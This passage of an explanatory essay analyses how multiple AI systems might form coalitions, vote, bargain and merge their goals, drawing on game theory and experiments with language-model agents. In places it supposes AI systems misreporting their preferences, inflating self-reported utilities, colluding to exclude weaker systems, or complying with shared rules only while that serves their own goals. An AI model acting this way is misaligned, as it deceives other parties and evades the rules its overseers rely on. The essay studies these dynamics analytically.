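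That reasoning assumes that allies keep their promises once they have won. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study what happens when allies can't be relied on to do that. In their model, a group with more than half of the total strength can exclude everyone else, and its members can then do the same to each other. Each party's first priority is to stay in, and its second is to have as large a share of the remaining strength as possible.

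If three parties A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two have a majority, so B and C could exclude A. But C would then have more than half of the remaining strength (5 of 9) and could exclude B. B foresees this and refuses. A refuses to join either B or C against the other for the same reason, so all three stay together.

Great strength that falls short of a majority can lead the other parties to exclude its holder. If a party of strength 10 joins the original three, whose strengths are 3, 4 and 5, those three have 12 of the 22 points. They can exclude the newcomer, and they know that they can safely stay together afterwards. None of them wants it as an ally, because it is stronger than any two of them combined. A newcomer of strength 2 could instead join 3 and 4 in excluding 5. Those three would have 9 of the 14 points, and they would stay together because the weaker member of any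 pair would again be at risk.

A more even distribution of power doesn't always protect the weakest party either. If the strengths are 3, 4 and 4, the two strongest can exclude the third without fear, because neither would then have more than half of the remaining strength. In the example with 3, 4 and 5, the weakest party was safe only because the other two couldn't trust each other.

Reliable commitments between AI systems would remove that protection. If the parties with 4 and 5 points can inspect each other's code and verify a promise not to turn on each other, they can exclude the party with 3. They could also exclude it by redistributing strength, if strength consists of something transferable such as computing power. If they took its 3 points and gave 2 to the party with 4 and 1 to the party with 5, each would have 6 and neither could dominate the other. The weakest AI systems may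 therefore lose from better tools for cooperation, which are usually presented as a benefit to all, if only the strong can use these tools with each other.

In this model, A, B and C stay together when their strengths are 49, 30 and 21, or 50, 30 and 20. When their strengths are 51, 29 and 20, A can exclude both of the others. The outcome changes abruptly at half the total, as it does under the vote, but below that point the weaker parties are safer than their voting power suggests.

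#### Coalitions of language models

There is little evidence on how AI agents form coalitions. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round the agents considered whether to switch teams, and one of them could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of forming the teams.

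When Guo and colleagues asked the agents only which team they preferred, 41.8% of the episodes ended in a stable arrangement. The figure rose to 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the members' skills, the value of each team and the cost of coordinating it. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to agents answering more consistently. With the most detailed prompt, agents gave the same answer to the same comparison 86% of the time, up from 64% with the simplest one.

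These rates measure whether agents stick to their stated preferences, so an agent that consistently prefers a team that is worse for it still counts towards stability. The researchers assign each team a value based on its best member in each skill, minus a coordination penalty that rises with team size, and divide this equally among the members. By that formula, the stronger of the two GPT-4 agents gets about 0.57 by working alone and less than 0.20 in any team of two, and larger teams do even worse. All six agents should therefore work alone, but some of the stable arrangements in the paper contain teams.

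Stability here also means only that no single agent wants to switch. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out, a group might still gain by leaving together. For example, two agents may each see no benefit in leaving alone but a large one in forming a new team. The paper's lower bound on the probability of stability falls with each added agent. If each agent misjudges its options 5% of the time, the bound is at most 70% for six agents and guarantees nothing for twenty.

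The experiment doesn't test the kind of coalition Acemoglu and his co-authors describe. No agent could exclude another or take its resources, and any agent could join a team without the members' consent. Researchers would have to give the agents unequal strength and let the winners turn on each other to test whether language models would identify the danger in an alliance of 4 and 5 against 3.

### More sophisticated agents and a scarce resource

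AI agents can also affect each other without negotiating or voting, by using the same resource at the same time. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that shared a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If there was room for all the agents that tried, each of them gained a point and each of the others lost one. If too many tried, the resource was overloaded, so those that tried lost a point and those that held back gained one.

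The agents ran on small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Agents that Johnson calls followers tended to try when their model predicted enough room, while anti-followers tended to do the opposite. Johnson compared five populations:

- Identical agents that each tried at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven.
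- Identical agents that could learn, by adjusting how far they followed their model's prediction.
- Agents with different models but no learning.
- Agents with different models that could learn.
- Agents with different models that could learn and also formed groups with similar agents.

When there was room for fewer than four agents, the random ones caused the least overload, and the identical learning agents caused the most. With room for four or more, the two most sophisticated populations did best and almost eliminated overload. The curves crossed at a capacity of about half the number of agents. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. Group formation reduced overload when capacity was scarce and slightly increased it when capacity was plentiful.

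When the resource had room for only one agent, the population with groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Random agents that each try with probability 1/7 would overload it in about 26%. But this comparison favours the random agents, because Johnson set their probability using the capacity and the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither.

Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, followers in the population with groups won 84.2% of rounds. At least 75 of those 84 percentage points must have come from staying out while others crowded in, because the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds and only agents that held back won those. The result shows that some agents learned to avoid a crowd, not that a few captured the resource and left the others worse off.

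The experiment tests sophistication under scarcity rather than unequal power, since every agent had one attempt per round and faced the same rewards, and none could reserve capacity or block another. The groups came from a mechanism that Johnson added, so the result doesn't show that agents would form them unprompted. He argues that such small models are realistic for devices that run AI locally. He also reports that Mori and colleagues put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game and found that larger, more capable models did worse, though none of these three is a current model.

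Concentration is still relevant, because agents that act alike behave like one large party. The seven agents typically formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Johnson measures the possible swings in demand by adding the squares of the group sizes, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 if all seven act together. Dividing 49 by 19 gives about 2.6, the effective number of parties when each group counts as one. When capacity is scarce, a smaller effective number means larger swings and more overload, even though every agent has the same power.

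Truly unequal power might have the opposite effect. An agent that could lock the others out would prevent overload by keeping the resource for itself. Researchers would have to record who got to use the resource, as well as how often it was overloaded, to tell whether the population was better off.

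## Which social choice rules could combine the values of many AI systems?

Every rule for combining rankings has at least one serious flaw, and rules that use utility numbers disagree about how to compare one party's gains with another's. AI systems that want a common rule therefore have to decide which flaws to accept. The rule also needs each system's preferences as input. For a system that acts for a principal, these can come from the principal's instructions. If a system has goals of its own, somebody has to find out what it prefers, and those preferences have to be consistent enough for the rule to use.

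### Do AI systems have values to combine?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for consistent preferences. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, to estimate the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

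The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μx, with a spread σx. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If a model's preferences are inconsistent, no set of averages and spreads will fit them well.

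For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues held back for testing, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled, compared with the 25% expected if a model had a fixed but random favourite in every pair. More capable models were generally more consistent. They also came closer to valuing gambles the way Nash's theory assumes, which a consistent ranking alone doesn't guarantee.

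One objection is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. Presenting the options in both orders stops a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference, but it doesn't remove the influence of the other words. A forced choice also gives the model no way to say it has no preference. In the study itself, answers depended on how the question was asked, since models denied ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly, but their choices between pairs implied that they did.

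A second problem is that one model can express many sets of preferences. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play individual American politicians and got a separate set of utilities for each. So consistent answers may only show that a model can stay in character. They are weak evidence that it has a goal it would give up other things to pursue.

Fitted utilities also only loosely predict behaviour. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often picked the option with the highest fitted utility, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6% of the time. Its stated values were also easy to change. Training it on the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's preferences from 73.2% to 90.6% of test cases. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

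Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, probably because their training data overlaps. Models with similar utilities can still have opposing interests, because many of the outcomes are about "you". For example, two AI systems may both give a high utility to "You receive $5,000" when only one of them can receive the money.

### Why rankings are hard to combine

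Suppose that the preferences are consistent, and that A, B and C vote on three plans for their shared cluster.

| System | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | x | y | z |
| B | 35 | y | z | x |
| C | 25 | z | x | y |

Plan x beats y by 65 votes to 35, y beats z by 75 to 25, and z beats x by 60 to 40. Each system has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the systems first vote on y against z and then on the winner against x, x wins. Starting with x against y leads to z, and starting with z against x leads to y.

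With 51, 29 and 20 votes, the cycle disappears because A wins every comparison. The group's ranking is therefore A's ranking, x, y, z, and the others' rankings have no effect on it.

Arrow's theorem shows that other rules can't avoid this kind of trade-off either. With three or more options, no rule for turning the parties' rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
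- The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If every party prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each party ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No party is a dictator whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Weighted majority voting fails the second condition when the votes are 40, 35 and 25, and the last condition when they are 51, 29 and 20. The Borda count avoids both problems in the 40/35/25 case. It gives an option two points for each vote that ranks it first and one point for each vote that ranks it second. Plan y gets 110 points, x gets 105 and z gets 85, so y wins. But if B moves x from last place to second, x gets 140 points and y still gets 110. The group now ranks x above y even though no party has changed which of the two it prefers, so the Borda count fails the fourth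 condition.

(Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition. It concerns removing options from a bargain, while Arrow's concerns changing how the parties rank them.)

One solution is to give up the first condition. With three options, majority voting can't produce a cycle if at least one option is nobody's last choice. This is the case when the options lie on a line, say from cautious to bold, and every party prefers options closer to its own favourite. In the example, each of the three plans is somebody's last choice.

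There is a hint that AI systems' values might sometimes line up like this. When Mazeika and colleagues compared preferences over American policies, a single dimension accounted for 74% of the variation, but their sample included politicians simulated by one model. Disputes over dividing resources are also much less orderly than disagreements over policy, as the earlier example of shifting coalitions showed.

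### Do language models vote strategically?

The Borda example also shows how a party can gain by lying. Suppose B's true ranking is y, x, z. If B votes honestly, x wins, but if B puts x last, y wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, provided that at least three options can win. Under any such rule, unless one party is a dictator, a party can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences.

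Using chance partly solves this problem. If A, B and C draw lots, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and adopt the favourite of whoever is drawn, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. But this method would never choose a compromise that everyone ranks second.

The theorem doesn't cover how often voters will find a lie that works. B has to predict the other ballots, and with the votes above, a wrong prediction could make z win. AI systems may be unusually good at such predictions if they can inspect each other or run copies of each other's models.

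*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability of language models to vote strategically in 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model is given its assigned preferences, the voting rule and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, to determine whether lying would get the model a better result than voting sincerely. It would in exactly half of the elections. Some versions of the prompt ask for a sincere vote or stress honesty, while others tell the model to get the best result it can.

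The paper gives only baselines for judging later results. It reports no results for language models, so it doesn't answer the question in its title. A voter that casts a random valid ballot improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible. The rate is 13% under the Borda count and 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

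These figures don't show which rule is safer against a skilled voter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard. So successful lies seem to be rare under the Borda count, but easier to learn than under instant-runoff voting.

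In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) let language models vote on each other's proposals. Their agents proposed laws for four dilemmas in AI governance, argued for them and cast one vote each over five rounds. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tied proposal earned 5. Some groups consisted of ten different open-weight models, and others of five copies of the same model.

In the mixed groups, equal votes didn't lead to equal success. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Another 30 rounds had no winner. Alliances were loose, and agents joined or left the winning side between rounds 39% of the time. An index of voting power would have given all ten agents the same score, because it ignores the ability to persuade others. (With only six runs per dilemma, the exact order of the models is uncertain.)

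Hota and Jokinen also conclude that mixing models makes agents less self-centred. In mixed groups, agents voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. In groups of copies, Llama 2 did so 87% of the time and Qwen3 74%. But the groups also differed in size, and an agent voting at random would choose itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. Group size fully explains the reported difference in how densely votes connected the agents. The densities of 0.11 and 0.25 are one vote divided by the number of other agents in the group, nine or four.

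The scoring also makes self-voting hard to interpret. If all ten agents vote for themselves, they tie and get 5 points each. If one proposal wins, the group gets 10 points, an average of 1 per agent. When everyone else is self-voting, an agent that changes its vote just makes another agent win. Groups whose agents mostly voted for themselves may therefore have played better, whether or not they did so on purpose. The agents had no stake in the laws beyond these points, so the experiment doesn't show how AI systems would vote on something they had preferences about.

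### Rules that use utility numbers

Welfare functions use more information than rankings contain. Suppose A and B are dividing a cluster. Having all of it is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and each one's utility is proportional to its share. Without an agreement, both get nothing. If u1 and u2 are the utilities of A and B, the Pareto frontier is u1/10 + u2/4 = 1. The last column of the table shows the effect of multiplying all of B's utilities by five.

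| Rule | Utilities of A and B | A's share of the cluster | A's share after rescaling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 5 and 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 and 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Egalitarian | 2.86 and 2.86 | 29% | 67% |
| Sum | 10 and 0 | 100% | 0% |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is half in this case. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible. Here that means both parties gain the same amount u, where u/10 + u/4 = 1. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives A the whole cluster, because each percentage point of it adds 0.1 to A's utility but only 0.04 to B's.

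The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions survive the rescaling because neither compares A's utility with B's. The egalitarian rule does compare them, since it has to know whether a gain of 2.86 means as much to A as to B. The sum doesn't need to know who is better off, but it does need to know whether an extra unit of utility is worth the same to both. (John Harsanyi's well-known argument for a weighted sum starts from how a group should treat gambles.)

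There is no agreed way to compare how strongly different people want something, and AI systems may be even harder to compare. A developer could multiply every reward in a system's training by five without intending to change what the system learns to do. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted describe each model's own choices, so they don't show whether GPT-4o wants something more than Llama does. If a rule relies on self-reported numbers, each party has a reason to inflate its own.

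A natural remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. In the cluster example, every split of the whole cluster then has the same total, so the rule can't choose between them. In other cases, the result depends on options that nobody would pick. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give an example with costs, where lower is better. Option x costs the two parties 2 and 4, y costs them 4 and 2, and z costs them 3 each. If each party's costs are divided by the range of that party's costs and then added up, x and y tie. If the costs of z change to 1 and 8, x beats y, although x and y haven't changed. A party could therefore shift the result by misreporting its cost for z.

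The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds even with utility numbers, if those numbers can't be compared between parties. The Nash product avoids the impossibility by measuring gains from the disagreement point, so its ranking of two agreements depends on a third outcome. A drawback is that the rule rewards a party for having a good fallback.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in the table only because the frontier is a straight line over its whole length. Suppose A can't use more than half of the cluster. The Nash solution is still 5 for A and 2 for B, because the limit rules out only deals that weren't chosen. But the most A could gain falls from 10 to 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes to 3.33 for A and 2.67 for B. Under that rule, a system benefits from convincing others that it could use the whole cluster.

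The Nash solution is odd in its own way, since a party can lose when better deals become available. Suppose A and B can reach a deal worth 75 to each, or one worth 100 to either of them and nothing to the other, or any lottery over these. A new technique then adds a deal worth 100 to A and 70 to B. The old deals remain available, and for any given gain to A, B can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves from 75 each to 100 for A and 70 for B. If the two systems had agreed to maximize the Nash product, B might therefore try to block research that could help both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would instead give each of them about 77.

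*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) presents the sum, the Nash product and the rule that favours the worst-off as members of one family. A single number sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. It is 0 for the sum, 1 for the Nash product and infinite for the worst-off rule. In the cluster example, a value of 1/2 gives A and B utilities of 7.14 and 1.14, while a value of 2 gives them 3.87 and 2.45. The answer is independent of the scale of each party's utilities only when the value is 1.

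The researchers also asked American adults to pick the best compromise for three equal groups of people. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. In cases where the two rules selected different proposals, 54% of answers matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. When charts accompanied the numbers, between 67% and 76% matched the Nash product. GPT-4's answers favoured it even more strongly.

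The gains here were all in dollars, days or years, so people can't have rejected the sum because the gains were impossible to compare. They seem to have disliked the inequality. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of people without charts chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The respondents were also outsiders with nothing to gain. A party to a bargain might be less attached to a rule if it loses half of the cluster under that rule.

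### When each system follows a different rule

Systems that follow different welfare functions can fail to agree even if each function is reasonable, as the earlier example of two conventions showed. Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 with simple learning programs, not language models. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In games with several efficient outcomes that favoured different players, the agents did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones.

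In one of these games, two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. The highest total came from always taking the coins that needed both players, but those coins benefited one player more than the other. An agent that cared about equality therefore sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. An agent that maximised the total could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

The agents that could switch rules failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable rule in common. This gives each side a reason to accept several rules. But if system A would accept either the sum or a fairer rule and system B accepts only the fairer one, they end up using B's rule. A developer may therefore want its system to appear less flexible than it is, and if both developers make their systems appear this way, the systems may fail to agree.

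Stastny and colleagues also show that reasonable rules can at least narrow the disagreement. Suppose outcome A gives two players 15 and 10, and outcome B gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers B, but A has the higher sum, product and minimum. No rule that treats the players alike and respects Pareto optimality would choose B, so a player that insists on it can't plausibly claim to be following a different idea of fairness.

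More intelligence may not solve the rest of the problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem, because each rule favours one side. In the cluster example, A prefers the Nash product, which gives it 5, and B prefers the egalitarian rule, which gives it 2.86. The parties could use one of the rules to make this choice, but each rule would select itself. The Nash product of the gains is 10 under the Nash solution and 8.2 under the egalitarian one, while the smaller gain is 2 under the Nash solution and 2.86 under the egalitarian one.

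The article compares this to differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Average offers from Western students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. If two AI systems learned such different standards in training, one might reject an offer that the other considered generous.

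More recent work suggests this problem may be milder among language models. Models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing, and the more capable ones give similar answers about values. In the supply-chain games of Liang and Xu, all nine models drifted towards an equal split. A shared habit would help them coordinate even if nobody could justify it. But an equal split is obvious only when the parties are dividing a single quantity. In the cluster example, equal hardware and equal utility are different outcomes, and a developer can train its system to argue for whichever suits the developer.

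### Why would a strong party accept an equal vote?

A party that can decide everything by itself, as A can, has no obvious reason to accept one vote among three. Under simple majority rule, B and C could vote to leave A with nothing, so A would at least want a guaranteed minimum or a veto over how the units are divided. Powerful states have struck this kind of bargain at the United Nations. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions mostly don't bind members. Security Council decisions can bind them, and five states hold vetoes there.

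With such protection, the losses from a fight can make an equal vote acceptable. Suppose each party expects a third of the 100 units under equal votes, and A has a 50% chance of winning all the remaining units in a fight. A does better with equal votes if the fight would destroy more than a third of the units. If A has an 80% chance of winning, the fight would have to destroy more than 58%. Even when A prefers an equal vote to a fight, it could still hold out for something better. When a fight would destroy half the units, the Nash solution in the earlier example gave the strongest party about 42 units.

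Holding out is riskier for A if the weaker parties, B and C, have committed to refusing unfair terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests AI systems could acquire such commitments by imitating people, or because training rewarded systems that were hard to exploit. A might then concede equal votes even though B and C would lose more from a fight than A would.

Equal votes can also be insurance against decline. Suppose three parties divide 100 units each round. Under weighted votes the leader takes all of them, and under equal votes each party gets a third. If party A's utility is the number of units it gets, it prefers equal votes only if it expects to lead less than a third of the time. If its utility is the square root of that number, leading a round gives it a utility of 10 and an equal share gives it about 5.8, so it prefers equal votes if it expects to lead less than 58% of the time.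 Leads among the best models have been short, so a developer might well find equal votes attractive. But they provide no insurance if the next leader can abolish them, and a system that expects its lead to grow doesn't need the insurance.

Legitimacy also matters. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that people's acceptance of an allocation depends on whether they see both the result and the procedure as fair. If B and C comply willingly with decisions in which they had an equal say, A can spend less on monitoring and enforcement. This research is directly relevant to AI systems that act for firms, because people decide whether a firm stays in the arrangement. There is much less reason to think that systems with their own goals would follow a rule because it was fair, and they might comply only as long as doing so served those goals.

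All three reasons are stronger before anyone knows who will be most powerful. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that today's developers can agree more easily than their more capable successors, because they know less about which arrangement would favour them and can see that conflict would be bad for everyone. Agreement may be even easier once one developer is clearly ahead, but the leader can then commit first to the rule it prefers. The others will adapt to that rule, even if they dislike it, if having no rule would be worse for them.

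## What happens when AI systems merge their goals into one?

AI systems that agree on a rule for combining their preferences still have to apply it to each new decision and check that everyone complies. They could instead build one new system, give it a goal that combines theirs, and hand it everything they own. This could save a lot of bargaining and enforcement. But they would have to trust the new system, and the most obvious way of combining their goals sometimes produces a system that one of them would refuse to build. Most of the ideas below are about AI systems with their own goals, but some are about people, firms or states that want to share a system.

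### Trading and merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai described the idea in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list. He starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that occur because the people who run a company don't fully share its owners' aims.

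AI systems might be able to merge without lasting agency costs. Suppose A and B build a third system whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, then give it all their information and hardware. If the new system has that goal, nobody needs to supervise it. Dai argues that A and B would need to check its goal only once, during construction, and that this seems much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running. A and B can both watch every step of building the new system, while an existing one could show them one program and run another.

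Dai conjectures that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a single system. He adds that minds unable to merge could each modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process might stop when two groups are left, because no one else would remain to act as the third party.

The case for merging depends on how many resources the alternatives require. If A and B can verify the goal of a new system, they could also build a small neutral system that only enforces their contracts. They would keep their own goals and assets and avoid using much of the resources that enforcement would otherwise take. Merging would then help only by avoiding repeated bargaining and preventing private information from blocking deals.

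A merger can also harm parties outside it. In the earlier example with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the two stronger parties could merge and then exclude the weakest without having to trust each other.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi provided the main argument for a weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to a merger, his theorem makes four assumptions:

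- Each original system values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The merged system values gambles in the same way, using a utility function of its own.
- If all the original systems prefer one option to another, so does the merged system. The options include gambles.
- All the systems agree on the probabilities.

It follows that the merged system's utility function must have the form

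U = w1 × U1 + w2 × U2 + … + wn × Un

where U1 to Un are the original utility functions and the weights w1 to wn are the same for every outcome.

The three deals from earlier show why other formulas fail. They are worth 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 to the two parties. If the merged system's utility is the product of the parties' utilities, the deals score 0, 0 and 16. A coin toss between the two lopsided deals scores 0 on average, so the system chooses the deal worth 4 to each, even though both parties would prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. With a weighted sum, the system never goes against both parties' preferences in this way, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

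The theorem doesn't specify the weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* explains that the original version allows some parties to count more than others, and that equal weights require a further assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Harsanyi's own argument for equal weights, in which a decision-maker assumes an equal chance of being any of the people affected. AI systems negotiating a merger know which party they are, so this argument gives a strong system no reason to accept equal weights. The weights have to come from bargaining, so they depend on fallbacks, patience and threats, as in any other deal.

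Harsanyi claimed that his results provided a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen later criticised these results as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2018). That dispute matters less for a merger, because A and B can use a weighted sum to direct their successor without claiming that the sum measures welfare.

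Bargaining may lead A and B to a deal that no weights single out. In the earlier example, they agreed to split 100 units of computing power 60 to 40, but with linear utilities no weighted sum favors that split over all others. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests modifying the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. For example, A and B could subtract from each party's utility a thousandth of the square of its units. Weights of about 0.511 for A and 0.489 for B would then produce the 60 to 40 split. But a small error in the weights changes the split considerably, and a weight of 0.52 for A would give it 68 units.

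### Paperclips, staples and a lottery

Less than two months after his proposal, Dai gave two examples in which rational systems would refuse to merge in this way (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008).

In one example, an AI system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another system has the same kind of goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a devastating war or by each converting half the universe. Both therefore have a reason to make a deal.

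Suppose a merged system would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and an 89% chance of reaching the staple goal. With equal weights, it would always make paperclips. The staple system can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the merged system still pursues only one goal unless the weights balance the two exactly.

A fair coin toss between the goals would give each side about a 45% chance of achieving its goal, which both might accept. But no system that maximises expected utility can value a toss above both of its possible results. The merged system would value the toss at 0.895 and paperclips at 0.9, so it would choose paperclips without tossing if it could. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was designed for individuals and may not suit systems that represent groups.

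One proposed fix is for the parties to bargain over a lottery. They agree on probabilities for different sets of weights, draw one set at random, and build a successor with those weights. That successor then maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* relies on something similar. Its machine can use a random number at the start to choose a policy, but must then stick to it.

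The repair also works when one side is stronger. Suppose a war would give the paperclip system a 60% chance of success and the staple system a 10% chance. If p is the probability that the successor makes paperclips, the paperclip system needs 0.9 × p to be at least 0.6, so p must be at least 67%. The staple system needs 0.89 × (1 − p) to be at least 0.1, so p can be at most 89%. The Nash solution with equal bargaining weights is halfway between these limits, at about 78%. The paperclip system then succeeds about 70% of the time and the staple system about 20%, each about ten percentage points more than in a war.

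A lottery isn't always a good idea. A 60% chance of getting the whole computing cluster is worth as much to A as a certain 60 units only if A's utility is linear. If its utility is the square root of its units, the lottery gives A an expected utility of 6, while the certain share gives it about 7.7. The frontier then curves, so fixed weights can select a split without a lottery.

The lottery's main weakness is that the loser has a reason to back out. If the draw favours paperclips, the staple system would rather fight for its 10% chance than merge and get nothing. The parties therefore have to give up control of their assets before the draw. They also need a random number that neither controls. For example, they could each submit a sealed number from 1 to 100 and use the last two digits of the sum. This is fair if at least one of them picks its number at random and neither can see the other's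 number before submitting its own.

### Two guesses at a combination lock

In Dai's other example, two AI systems with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which is worth 2 units of utility in its best other use. The contents are worth 3 units to each system. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

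Each system on its own would try its guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. A try would then be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged system would keep the money. Both systems foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

An outsider might side with the merged system, because at most one of the systems' guesses can be right. If whoever opens the safe keeps the contents, the two systems' expected gains add up to 5.4, but together they can gain at most 3. The merger needs both systems' consent, though, and each judges it by its own beliefs.

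The systems might settle the disagreement by sharing their evidence. Dai rules this out by giving them different priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. It isn't clear how often advanced AI systems would disagree for this reason.

### How better predictions earn more weight

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch worked out what a joint system should do when its owners have different beliefs. It should follow a policy that is Pareto optimal when each owner judges it by their own beliefs. Critch had in mind people, companies or states that share a machine, but the mathematics also applies to AI systems with goals of their own.

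Critch proved that such a system has to do two things. It has to use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the system then observed. For two parties with weights wA and wB that gave the observation probabilities pA and pB, A's new weight is

wA × pA / (wA × pA + wB × pB)

If the weights start equal and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, A's new weight is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and B's is 0.1.

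*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

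The table shows how the robot scores its options when it sees a red cake.

| Option | Fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Updated weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

With the updated weights, the robot gives the cake to Alice. No fixed weights would produce the policy both owners prefer. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and if it is above two thirds, Alice gets it all.

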